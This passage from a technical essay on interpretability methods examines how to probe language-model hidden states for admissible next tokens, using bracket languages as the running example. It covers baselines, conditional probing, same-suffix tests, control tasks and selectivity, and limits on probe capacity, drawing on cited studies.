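In theory the quantity is never negative, since the second probe can give h zero weight. Estimates from real data can still be negative, because h adds thousands of inputs and the second probe may overfit.

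Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo and RoBERTa, two text encoders from the late 2010s, using linear probes and the input embedding as the baseline. They tested five properties, including part of speech and sentiment, but no admissible sets. In ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, a smaller gap. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech decays in later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the information already in the embedding decays. An admissibility probe could show the same false decline, because the current token is harder to decode from some layers than from others.

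To measure what the activation adds, the baseline has to go into both probes. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* tests the reverse, adding the log-probability of the text as an extra feature to a grammaticality probe on hidden states. This helped little, which suggests that the hidden states already contain most of what log-probability could contribute, but it doesn't show how much more they contain.

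### The gain depends on the data

Even a correct estimate of usable information changes with the test data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. The probe's target depended on the studies' sampling variances, which were part of the input and served as the baseline, and on how much the studies' true effects differed, which the model had to infer. Adding the hidden state to the baseline raised the share of variance explained by 0.58 on the original data, but by only 0.31 after Garg shifted the data so that sampling variance dominated. The most that the full input could add to the baseline also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The hidden state supplied about 95% of that maximum in both cases, so the smaller gain did not show that the representation had deteriorated.

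This correction is easy for admissible sets because the prefix determines the set. A perfect prediction therefore has zero loss, and a hidden state can add at most the baseline's loss. A state that tracks nesting perfectly adds 0.53 bits to the information from the current token on strings of two pairs and 0.69 bits on strings of three. Dividing each gain by the corresponding baseline loss gives 100% in both cases.

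A large gain still doesn't show that the model computed the constraint. If the baseline uses the last two tokens, a state that only copied the third-last token would produce the full gain of 0.47 bits on the two-pair strings. Researchers can add more tokens to the baseline, but the table of token combinations soon becomes too large to fill. Instead, they can choose prefixes whose recent tokens don't help predict which next tokens are admissible.

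### Same-suffix tests

| Prefix | Length | Still open | Admissible besides the openers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "( )" | 2 | nothing | END |
| "(" | 3 | ( | ) |
| "[" | 3 | [ | ] |

A predictor limited to the last two tokens must predict the same set for all three prefixes, so it gets at most one right. If the prefixes occur equally often, its exact-set accuracy can't exceed one third, regardless of its size or the amount of training data.

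A predictor that is also given the position can get two of the three prefixes in this test right. The first prefix has an even number of tokens and the others an odd number, and a prefix of odd length always has an unclosed bracket. Prefixes of equal length avoid this problem. For example, "[ ]", "( (" and "[ [" all have four tokens and end alike, but they admit END, ")" and "]" respectively.

Another shortcut is to count the openers and closers of each type, which was enough to predict the missing bracket in the LSTM experiment that Suzgun and colleagues discuss. Counts cannot distinguish "( [ [ ]" from "[ ( [ ]", because both prefixes contain the same four tokens in a different order. Both leave one round and one square bracket open, but the only closer allowed next is "]" after the first and ")" after the second. Their third-last tokens still differ. Adding "[ ]" to the end of each gives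 "( [ [ ] [ ]" and "[ ( [ ] [ ]", which share their last four tokens, and adding more pairs makes the shared ending as long as the experimenter likes.

It makes sense to count a pair as correct only if the probe gets both members right. Any deterministic predictor that sees only the shared ending then scores zero, and guessing independently between the two closers scores 25%. The training data should also include some matched pairs, because on ordinary short strings, answering END after every closer is right so often that training barely penalises a probe for relying on it. Such a probe could fail the test even when the hidden state holds the constraint.

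A probe that passes this test has used information from before the shared ending. The model may have computed which bracket is open, or attention may have only carried the earlier tokens forward, with the probe computing the open bracket from them. A long shared ending makes the second possibility less likely but can't rule it out, so experiments also need limits on the probe and a comparison with an untrained network.

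### Queries with misleading wording

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used a looser version of this idea in *Structured but Silent*. They trained linear probes to decode what kind of help a user's request calls for, rather than admissibility. The probes predicted whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. They were trained on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state at the last prompt token of four models with seven to nine billion parameters. The three baselines were classifiers that used the text of the request, represented as a bag of words, as word and character n-grams, or as sentence embeddings from a separate model, E5.

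On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes got all three properties right in 92.5–94.8% of cases and the baselines in 83.3–86.0%. Choo and colleagues then tested 220 requests whose wording suggests a wrong answer. For example, one request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like a reference to live inventory, but the request already contains the number it asks for. On these 220 requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.5% and the baselines 35.9–38.6%. Its lead over the best baseline was 22 points, up from 8 on the ordinary requests.

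The larger lead is good evidence that the hidden states contain something that word statistics don't capture. But the probe's own score also fell by a third, so it evidently relied on some of the same misleading cues. The misleading requests are also a weaker test than a same-suffix test, because they are only hard for these three baselines, whereas the shared ending in a bracket test makes success impossible for every predictor with the same limited input. A better text classifier might close part of the gap. Choo and colleagues compare separate scores and don't report a probe that receives both the text features and the hidden state, so the 22 points don't measure how much information the hidden state adds.

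### Held-out combinations and vocabularies

If an experimenter randomly splits positions between training and test data, the same short endings appear in both, and a probe can do well by memorising them. One remedy is to withhold certain combinations from training. A table of the last three tokens scored 100% on the two-pair strings. But if the training data contain no prefix ending in "[", the table has to fall back on "( )" for such a prefix and wrongly predicts END.

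A lookup table fails on combinations of the last three tokens that were held out of training, but a small network trained on the last three tokens may not. It could learn from the other combinations that an opener in the third-to-last position admits its matching closer. The probe therefore has to beat such a network trained on the same split.

A stricter split withholds a whole vocabulary from training. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* uses sequences that follow one of six patterns, such as ABBA, which is written as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another with no words in common. Each sequence contains two complete examples and the first three words of a third. A linear probe is trained to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested on the other. Its input is only what a single layer adds to the hidden state, which excludes most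 of the earlier contributions, including the embedding. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, roughly where a separate probe for the last visible word was least accurate.

The target is related to admissibility because the pattern and the three visible words together determine the fourth. A table of words can only guess the pattern, with a one in six chance of being right. A baseline that records only which recent words repeat would do much better. The three visible words narrow the six patterns to two, and whether the last two words of the preceding example are equal decides between those, so five words are enough to identify the pattern. A linear probe can't readily detect such repetitions from copies of words it never saw in training, so successful transfer suggests that the model itself compared the words. It doesn't show that the model tracked anything beyond the last five words.

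A vocabulary split raises a further difficulty for admissible sets because the labels are themselves tokens. A probe trained on round and square brackets has never had to output "}". The experimenter can instead ask a question that doesn't name a token, such as whether END is admissible, and test the probe on curly brackets.

Experimenters can also choose the training examples so that a nuisance variable no longer predicts the label. Language models usually give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, so a grammaticality probe might be detecting probability. To test this, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fits probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probes relied on probability, they should fall to chance on new sentences. For brackets, experimenters can similarly oversample nested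 strings until END is the correct next token after only a third of the closers, and each of the two types of closer is correct after another third.

### Removing a nuisance variable by regression

Researchers sometimes try to remove the baseline's information from the hidden state instead of giving it to the probe. They regress each dimension of the state on the nuisance variable and train the probe on the residuals, as the study of code correctness did with prompt length. If the variable is the current token's identity, this is equivalent to subtracting the average state for that token.

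In that study, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, the probe's AUROC was 0.881 on the raw states and 0.842 on the residuals, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The residuals might still encode length nonlinearly, but three nonlinear models trained on length alone scored no higher than 0.657, so even perfect recovery of length could not by itself explain the probe's 0.842.

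The current token is a much more serious nuisance because it predicts the admissible set so well. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is ±1 after an opener and ±3 after a closer, with both signs equally common. The mean is zero in both cases, so subtracting it changes nothing. A linear probe can't tell openers from closers by this coordinate, but a nonlinear probe can by using its absolute value.

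Three studies from 2026 show how much can remain, though none of them concerns admissible tokens:

- *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) removes chemical composition from the states of models of molecules and materials, then tries to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Linear regression explained practically none of the variance, but boosted decision trees explained 68–95% of it.
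- In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), the removal method was LEACE, which guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the removed concept. On a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe duly scored an AUROC of 0.47, but a small neural network scored 0.96.
- *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) reports a case in which linear removal made things worse. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it raised the nonlinear recoverability of a decision based on surface features from 0.581 to 0.827.

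*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* recommends linear probes for residuals, which seems right. Removal can also take away too much. After an opener, the token determines the admissible set, so subtracting the token's average state removes whatever that average revealed about the set. To check whether the removal itself caused the damage, *World Properties without World Models* repeats it once with random directions that account for the same variance and once with nuisance vectors matched to the wrong items. For admissibility, conditional probing is usually the better choice. It compares a probe given the token with a probe given both the token and the hidden state, so leftover traces of the token in the hidden state give the second probe little advantage.

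### A count that only rises

An experiment in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Chen and Wan, 2023) shows what can go wrong without any of these controls. Chen and Wan asked models to write a sentence containing up to five given keywords. They labelled each token of the response with the number of keywords used so far and trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict that count. The count is related to admissibility because the sentence may end only when all the requested keywords have been used. But the count alone doesn't determine whether the sentence may end, because four is enough if the instruction listed four keywords but not if it listed five.

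The predictions correlated with the true counts at 0.845 to 0.898 across four models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and were off by 0.53 to 0.68 keywords on average. Chen and Wan concluded that the models may keep a record of which constraints they have met.

But the count starts at zero and never falls, so it rises with position in any successful response. In Chen and Wan's own example, "She sat in the chair and he shaved her head", the labels including the full stop are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Position alone correlates with these labels at 0.97, and the best straight line is off by 0.24 keywords on average. That line is fitted to a single sentence. Position would predict the count less well across responses with different lengths and numbers of keywords, but how much less would have to be measured.

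Chen and Wan report no baseline for position or the current token, and no comparison with random labels or an untrained model. Their correlations could therefore come from a probe that mostly decodes how far the sentence has progressed. Conditional probing could test this, with position, the current token and the number of requested keywords as the baseline. A version of the same-suffix test could also test it by comparing pairs of responses that have reached the same length and end in the same words, where one has used a keyword that the other still lacks.

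## Control tasks and selectivity when the label is a set

Comparing prefixes that end the same way limits what a probe can get from the recent tokens, but it doesn't measure how well the probe could do by memorising an arbitrary set for each token. A *control task* measures this by replacing the real labels with random ones, which a probe can get right only by memorising them.

### Hewitt and Liang's method

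Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method for part-of-speech tagging. Their probe read the hidden state of each word and chose one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control has three steps:

1. Draw a random tag for each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) and use that tag wherever the word occurs. In Hewitt and Liang's illustration, "ran" has tag 10 in both example sentences.
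2. Train a new probe of the same kind, on the same hidden states, to predict the random tags.
3. Test both probes on new text and subtract. The *selectivity* is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

The tags are random, so the language model can't have learned them during its own training. A probe can learn them because each word keeps its tag, but it has to identify the word from the hidden state and memorise which tag goes with it. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could do better than guessing on new text. A probe also has to guess the tag of any word that was missing from its training text. The highest possible control score is therefore the share of test words that appear in the probe's training text, plus whatever it gets by guessing on the rest.

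In a second task, the probe had to find each word's parent in a dependency tree, which links every word to the word it depends on. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, which attached the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They used these rules because sentences differ in length, so a random position would not work as a label.

They ran both tasks on the first layer of the text encoder ELMo, with about 40,000 newspaper sentences for training. With default settings, the accuracies in per cent were as follows.

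| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency parent | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency parent | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Probes with a hidden layer memorised more of the random tags, but even the linear probe got 71.2% of them right, with 45 tags to choose from. A few very frequent words make up much of any text, so a probe can do well by memorising only those words.

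Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang interpreted ELMo's layers. The linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggested that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because the probe can identify the word more easily there, which helps it guess the part of speech.

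This interpretation implies that the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by repeating a part-of-speech control on a random model, where control accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods. In Hewitt and Liang's data, by contrast, the linear probe memorised more from an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors (about 76%) than from ELMo itself. Whether control accuracy rises or falls evidently depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from the hidden states.

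This complicates comparisons between the layers of current models. Rizwan and colleagues found that the current token is hardest to recover roughly halfway through the network. Selectivity could therefore peak in the middle layers even if the real score were the same at every layer, because the random labels are harder to memorise there.

### Random sets as labels

To adapt the method to admissible sets, the researcher lists the admissible set at every training position, keeping duplicates. For each token in the vocabulary, the researcher draws one set from this list at random, so common sets are more likely to be drawn. That set becomes the control label wherever the token is the last one read. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe to predict the control sets and scores it with the same metric used for the real sets, such as exact-set accuracy.

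Drawing whole sets from the real data gives the control sets realistic sizes. With a large vocabulary, each token also appears in them about as often as in the real sets. Deciding separately for each candidate token whether it belongs to the set would produce sets that the grammar never allows. On the bracket strings with two pairs, the real set contains ")" at 10 of the 32 positions, "]" at another 10 and END at the remaining 12. Separate draws with these frequencies would include exactly one of the three only 45% of the time. The other sets would contain, for example, both closers or none of the three. Such a control could be harder or easier than the real task for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

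*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) adapts the control to another kind of label. Its probe predicts a probability for each span of words in a sentence. Its control draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every pair of words and assigns that number to any span that begins with one of the words and ends with the other.

### Memorising labels and predicting them from the token

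Selectivity is not a substitute for the current-token baseline, though both concern token identity. The baseline measures how far the real labels follow from the current token, whereas selectivity measures how far the probe can memorise arbitrary labels for tokens. A probe can therefore be highly selective on a task that the current token fully determines.

A language might have 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, all equally frequent, with valid strings that alternate between the two, starting with a noun and ending with a verb. Any verb is admissible after a noun, and any noun or END is admissible after a verb. A table that maps each current token to its admissible set is always correct, so the current-token baseline scores 100% and a probe on hidden states cannot score higher.

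Suppose the hidden state records only whether the last word was a noun or a verb. A probe on this state scores 100% on the real task. The control assigns each of the 2,000 words one of the two sets at random. Because the state is the same for every noun, the probe gives the same answer for all of them, and likewise for the verbs. It gets about 51% right, so its selectivity is about 49 points, close to the maximum for a task with two equally common answers.

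According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". This is true of the example in one sense, because the state sorts words into two classes and the probe doesn't have to learn 2,000 separate associations. But the state contains no information about any earlier word, so the probe hasn't found a represented constraint, which would have to go beyond what the recent tokens give.

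Part-of-speech tagging comes fairly close to this situation. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) estimated how much information about parts of speech is in the hidden states of BERT, another early text encoder, and how much is in word vectors that ignore context. BERT's states contained more in only five of eleven languages. They concluded that words are not very ambiguous in part of speech, so most of what a tagger needs is available from the word alone. For dependency labels, BERT's states contained more information in every language they analysed, but at most 12% more.

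Pimentel and colleagues call the context-free vectors a "control function", by analogy with control tasks, but this is a baseline because the labels stay real and only the probe's input changes. Readers of a study that "used a control" therefore need to check whether it randomised the labels or restricted the input.

A probe can have positive selectivity even when the layers under study have learned nothing. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison, a probe on an untrained LSTM reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech, with a selectivity of 20.6 points. The LSTM's input vectors came from the trained ELMo, but the layers that combined them across the sentence had random weights.

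### Four tokens are too few

The bracket language has the opposite problem. The probe reads hidden states after only four token types, "(", "[", ")" and "]", so the control amounts to a table with four entries. Any probe that can tell the four tokens apart will memorise it. A linear probe can memorise it as long as the four token vectors don't lie in a common plane, which is very likely in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

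Suppose a probe tracks nesting perfectly and also has access to the current token. It scores 100% on both the real sets and the random ones, so its selectivity is zero. A probe that knows only the current token scores 87.5% on the real sets of the two-pair strings and 100% on the random ones, so its selectivity is −12.5 points. Selectivity still ranks the probes correctly, but only because it subtracts the same 100% from both, so it adds no information to the raw scores. Someone who saw only the zero would conclude that the perfect probe had failed.

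With so few types, the random labels also vary a lot between draws. If the sets come up in proportion to their frequency on the two-pair strings, about 15% of draws contain no set with END. In about 4% of draws, all four tokens have the same set, so a constant guess solves the control. Averaging over many draws removes this noise but doesn't solve the main problem, because a probe that can read the token memorises the labels in every draw.

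Even with a larger vocabulary, a probe could get a high control score by memorising the random sets for a few frequent tokens. In a format such as JSON, quotation marks, commas, colons and brackets account for a large share of positions, so the probe could fail on most of the rest of the vocabulary and still score well.

### Contexts that never recur

One remedy is to define types by longer contexts. If a type is the last two tokens instead of the last one, the control assigns a random set to each pair. Longer contexts make the table longer, but combinations that can't occur in a valid string, such as "( ]", don't need entries.

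| Tokens in the context | Number of types in the bracket language |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 48 |
| 4 | 160 |
| 6 | 1,720 |
| 8 | 17,888 |

A probe could probably memorise 14 random sets almost as easily as four, but 17,888 would be too many for most probes. But as contexts get longer, more and more of those in the test data will be missing from the training data. The control then becomes impossible to learn, for any probe and any hidden state. If r is the share of test positions whose type occurs in the training data, and g is the score from guessing, the highest control score that a probe can expect is

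r + (1 − r)g

On the two-pair strings, g is 37.5%. The control can reach 75% if 60% of test positions have a familiar type, but it can't be expected to exceed 37.5% if none do. In that second case, a perfect probe has a selectivity of 62.5 points. A probe that uses only the current token still has a selectivity of 50 points, which also looks like strong evidence. The control score is low only because the types are new. Subtracting it therefore raises selectivity for a reason unrelated to the hidden state.

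There may be a useful range in between, with too many types for the probe to memorise but few enough that most of them recur. Even in that range, the control score can be low because of how the hidden state stores the tokens. To memorise a random set for each pair of tokens, the probe has to recognise the pair, and a hidden state can contain both tokens without making their combination easy to read. A linear probe on separate copies of the two tokens can only add a contribution from each, which is not enough to fit arbitrary labels for all the pairs. Such a probe would score low on the control task but could still use each token separately on the real task.

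### Negative control scores in a study of Pythia

Both problems occur in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), which studies Pythia, a family of openly available language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The paper trains linear probes for twelve properties on 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and measures each probe by its selectivity. Five of the properties are statistics of short token sequences, such as the probability of the current token given the previous one, and the other seven are grammatical or semantic classes; none of the twelve is an admissible set.

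For the five statistics, the control drew a random value for each type. A type was a single token, a pair or a triple, depending on the statistic. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does only as well as always predicting the average. A probe that does worse gets a negative score, with no lower limit.

Wang and colleagues kept the types in the training and test data separate. This is sensible for the real task because it prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising. The probe could still generalise to new pairs and triples, whose individual tokens did appear in training. In the control, though, the random values of the training types are unrelated to those of the test types. The control probe fitted its training values, but its R² on the test data was negative at every checkpoint.

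Because the control scores were negative, selectivity was higher than the real score on all five tasks. On some of them it exceeded 1, which is impossible for R². At the end of training, the best layer of the larger model reached a real R² of 0.886 for the log-probability of single tokens, but only 0.179 for the information that a token two places back adds about the current one. Selectivity overstates both results, which matters more for the weaker one.

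On the seven classification tasks, the training and test data shared word types, so the probe could learn the control. Two of the tasks had negative selectivity at every checkpoint of both models. One was the distance and direction from a word to its parent in the dependency tree, in nine classes, and the other was the word's depth in the tree, in twelve. Wang and colleagues explain that a linear probe can easily read a word's identity from the hidden state, which is all the control requires, whereas distance and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence. The same pattern is clearest in the bracket language. Selectivity on the two tree tasks still rose steadily during training, so the probes were evidently getting better at decoding the real labels. Wang and colleagues recommend caution when interpreting results with negative selectivity.

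They also plotted the real and control scores separately. The control scores changed very little during training, so for many tasks the selectivity curve was the curve of real scores shifted up or down. In such cases the control barely changes conclusions about when a model learns something, but it greatly changes how strong the result looks at any point in training.

Another experiment in the study comes closer to admissibility. A probe read the hidden state just before a verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. The grammar normally admits only one of these, although this is a single feature of the next word and not a full set of tokens. The control tied its random labels to the last token before the verb. Wang and colleagues also built a more useful comparison, a current-token baseline, which scored 84.7%, against 66.9% for always guessing whichever of singular or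 plural was more common. The probe on the smaller model reached about 93%, roughly eight points above the current-token baseline.

The last token may predict so much because of how the sentences were selected. Every sentence in this dataset has one to four nouns between subject and verb that differ from the subject in number. If the noun just before the verb usually has the wrong number, a table can learn to predict the opposite number. Selecting sentences to make one simple rule fail can therefore allow a different simple rule to work well, and the selectivity score would not reveal this.

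*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in words, instead treats disjoint types as a reason to omit the control task. It argues that a probe can't have memorised labels for words it has never seen. This seems right, and it avoids the inflated scores of the Pythia study. But new words may still share simple cues with the old ones, such as length, since longer words tend to contain more copies of any given letter. A split by type therefore rules out memorisation, but the baselines are still needed.

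### Shuffling the real labels within a type

Another kind of control preserves the relationship between type and label and removes only the information beyond it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict which hidden states lead to success on a question. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could score well by identifying only the position. One control follows Hewitt and Liang and gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which states are labeled successful. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC than those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen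 2.5 7B.

The equivalent control task for admissible sets is to shuffle the real sets among positions with the same current token, separately in the training and test data. In the bracket language, this changes nothing after an opener. After a closer, the shuffled sets are unrelated to nesting, so the control probe scores the same as the current-token baseline.

The three controls give very different results for the same two probes. The figures below use the set frequencies of the two-pair strings and assume that each control probe learns as much as it can.

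| Control | Control score | Selectivity of a perfect probe | Selectivity of a probe that knows only the current token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random set for each token | 100% | 0 | −12.5 |
| Random set for each context, all test contexts new | 37.5% | 62.5 | 50 |
| Real sets shuffled among positions with the same token | 87.5% | 12.5 | 0 |

Only shuffling labels within tokens gives zero to the probe that uses only the token and a positive score to the probe that tracks nesting. This works because the control measures how well the token predicts the real labels. It therefore no longer measures how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels. Like subtracting a baseline, it can still undervalue a hidden state that contains only information missing from the token.

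A control with shuffled labels can show only that a probe uses more than the cues the shuffle preserves. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on bracket strings and probed them for depth (the number of open brackets), not for admissible sets. The control swapped whole sequences of labels between strings, so a bracket's position still partly predicted its label but its token no longer did. Control accuracy was about 24%, the same as for a baseline given only the position, while the real probes reached 100%. The 76-point gap, which Jiang reports as selectivity, shows that the probes used more than position. It doesn't rule out a simple count of openers and closers, which Jiang points out gives the depth exactly.

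In another experiment, Jiang probed for the type of the latest unclosed opener and used stricter controls. Each test position came directly after a closer, and the unclosed opener was at least eight tokens back. Probes given only the current token or only the position were right about half the time, which is chance with two options. But a probe given the count of each bracket reached 75.5% accuracy, which a control that preserves only position would not have revealed. Jiang therefore built a test set in which the counts and the last four tokens were the same for both answers, so that predicting from them gave exactly 50% accuracy.

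Jiang trained a four-layer transformer to output the open bracket's type, and on this test set a linear probe decoded that type from the third layer with 96.1% accuracy. In transformers trained on the same strings to output the depth, or a two-way version of it, the probe's accuracy did not exceed 57.2% at any layer. This comparison is in some ways more informative than random labels, because it keeps the probe, the strings and the real labels the same and changes only the network's training. If the probe could work out the open bracket from traces of the input, it should have done so in the depth-trained transformers too.

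Jiang also trained networks to output the next valid closing bracket. When a bracket is open, this closer and the two openers are the only admissible tokens, so the target practically determines the admissible set. The probe's accuracy on the transformer was 53.2% at the first layer, 98.9% at the second and 100% at the last two. Since the network was trained on these labels, the result doesn't show that an ordinary language model holds the same information.

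### What to report

A selectivity score is hard to interpret without the real and control scores used to compute it. Selectivity can be zero because the probe got everything right on both tasks, as in the bracket language, or because it failed on both. It can be high because the probe decodes the real sets well or because it could not have learned the random ones. Researchers should report both scores, along with the score from guessing and, for random labels, the spread over several draws.

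The raw scores are also necessary because not everyone uses the same formula for selectivity, and readers need both accuracies to convert between versions. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) divides the difference between task and control accuracy by the control accuracy, and treats values above about 0.5 as high. By this formula, Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe gets 0.37, and even a perfect probe with the same control accuracy would get only 0.40. The 2025 study uses shuffled labels that have no connection with the text, which should keep the control accuracy low and the ratio high.

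The definition of a type also needs to be explicit. A type could be the current token, the last n tokens, the position or a combination of these. How the control assigns labels needs to be explicit too, because giving each type a fixed random set tests something different from shuffling labels within types.

Finally, researchers should report the share of test positions whose type occurs in training, because it sets the ceiling on a control with fixed random labels. If 95% of test positions have a type seen in training and the control probe still scores poorly, the probe could not memorise the labels from those hidden states. If the share is close to zero, memorising the training labels cannot help on the test set, and it is better to leave selectivity out and compare the real score with the token and n-gram baselines on the same split.

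## Probe capacity and untrained networks

Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise labels, but a probe can also compute the admissible set from information about past tokens in the hidden states. If the rule is simple, the probe can do this without memorising a table, so a low control-task score doesn't rule this out. Hewitt and Liang note that if the hidden states losslessly encode the text, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

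### A probe that does the parsing

Suppose a hidden state contains only separate copies of the last three tokens. The network hasn't computed whether an earlier "[" makes "]" admissible, but a nonlinear probe can. One of the probe's hidden units can detect when the third-last token is "[", the second-last is an opener and the last is a closer, and the probe can then output "]".

On strings of two pairs, even a linear probe can identify which of ")", "]" and END is admissible next. It gives ")" one point for each round opener among the three tokens it reads and subtracts one for each round closer. It scores "]" the same way using square brackets. If the last token is an opener, the matching closer gets an extra point. END always gets half a point. The token with the highest score is correct at all 32 positions, even though the network only copied tokens.

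The linear probe fails on longer prefixes. When several brackets are open, the latest has to outweigh all the earlier ones, so recent openers need much larger weights. Each closer also has to cancel the opener it matches. A closer in second-last place may match the opener directly before it or one five places earlier, and a single weight can't cancel both. Working through the inequalities shows that no linear probe on separate copies of the tokens is right for every nine-token prefix.

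A nonlinear probe can be large enough to do the parsing itself. The bracket language has 10,432 prefixes of nine tokens, so a probe with 10,432 hidden units could use one unit to recognise each prefix. This is an inefficient way to parse, but it would score 100%.

### Ways to limit a probe

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Linear form | The probe can add up features but can't make the effect of one depend on another |
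| Low rank | The number of directions in the hidden state that the probe can read |
| Few hidden units | The number of intermediate features that a nonlinear probe can compute |
| Weight decay | The size of the weights, which makes faint traces of a token harder to use |
| Dropout | Reliance on any single dimension, because training randomly blanks some of them |
| Less training data | The number of separate associations that the probe can learn |
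| Early stopping | The number of training steps |
| A single hidden state as input | Access to what the model holds at other positions |

Hewitt and Liang compared most of these limits on their part-of-speech task. Cutting a nonlinear probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy on random tags from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its accuracy on real tags barely changed (97.3% to 97.2%). Restricting the linear probe to rank 10 had a similar but smaller effect. Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences also helped, but on the dependency task it considerably reduced accuracy on the real labels. Weight decay worked at some settings, and early stopping did not help. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, was unreliable, and at a rate of 0.4 it slightly raised the nonlinear probe's accuracy on random tags.

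*Reasoning Theater* (2026) illustrates the last limit in the table. It trained probes to predict which answer DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, would eventually give to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe on single hidden states reached 31.85% accuracy, while a probe with its own attention mechanism, which read the states at many positions, reached 87.98%. The same attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.24%, which is evidence against memorisation. That control would not be enough for admissibility, because a probe that attends over the whole prefix can read the openers and closers from separate positions, even if no single hidden state combines them.

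Limits on probe capacity prevent memorising better than they prevent parsing. The linear rule for two-pair strings computes only two scores, one for round brackets and one for square brackets, so its weight matrix has rank 2, the lowest rank Hewitt and Liang tried. How strict a limit must be depends on how complicated the constraint is, given what the hidden state already contains.

### Why "linear" does not mean small

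For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe that scores every token has

50,000 × 4,096 = 204,800,000 weights,

plus 50,000 biases. That is more parameters than the whole of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units has about 54 million, roughly a quarter as many, because all 50,000 outputs share the same 1,000 features. A linear probe of rank 10 has about 590,000.

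Each token's admissibility is in effect a separate classifier with 4,097 parameters. Such a classifier can fit any labelling of 4,097 training positions, as long as no hidden state is an exact affine combination of the others. A researcher with only a few thousand labelled positions could therefore get a perfect training score on random labels. Linearity restricts how the probe combines features but is a poor guide to how much it can store. In the bracket language, where the probe chooses among three sets, a probe on the same hidden state needs only 12,291 parameters in total.

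Li and Subramani provide evidence of how much linear probes can memorize. Their probes predicted a word's dictionary form and its inflection (such as plural or past tense), not which next tokens are admissible. As a control, they gave each word form a random label. At the embedding layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whose states have 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe predicted inflection with 91.2% accuracy but also got about 87% of the random labels right, so its selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) was only 4.1 points.

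They also compared linear probes with nonlinear probes that had 64 hidden units. The results for the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, were as follows, with the control scores obtained by subtraction.

| Target | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | linear | 97.4 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Inflection | nonlinear | 97.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 |
| Dictionary form | linear | 79.6 | 65.0 | 14.6 |
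| Dictionary form | nonlinear | 85.7 | 77.8 | 7.9 |

Across models and languages, the linear probes were on average more selective than the nonlinear ones for both targets. Exceptions included inflection in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and several models on Turkish. Li and Subramani conclude that extra capacity tends to capture spurious correlations. The inflection result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the linear probe already scored 97.4%, so the nonlinear probe could improve very little on the real labels but much more on the random ones. The dictionary form is also largely determined by the word itself, so the real task resembles its own control.

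### The case for simple probes and the case for the best probe

Researchers who favor simple probes argue that a probe's success should reflect the representation. The more decisions a probe can make without the property in question, the less its accuracy shows about the hidden states. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) makes the same point about probes that can approximate any function, but it accepts that some nonlinear probes are justified and examines which families are principled.

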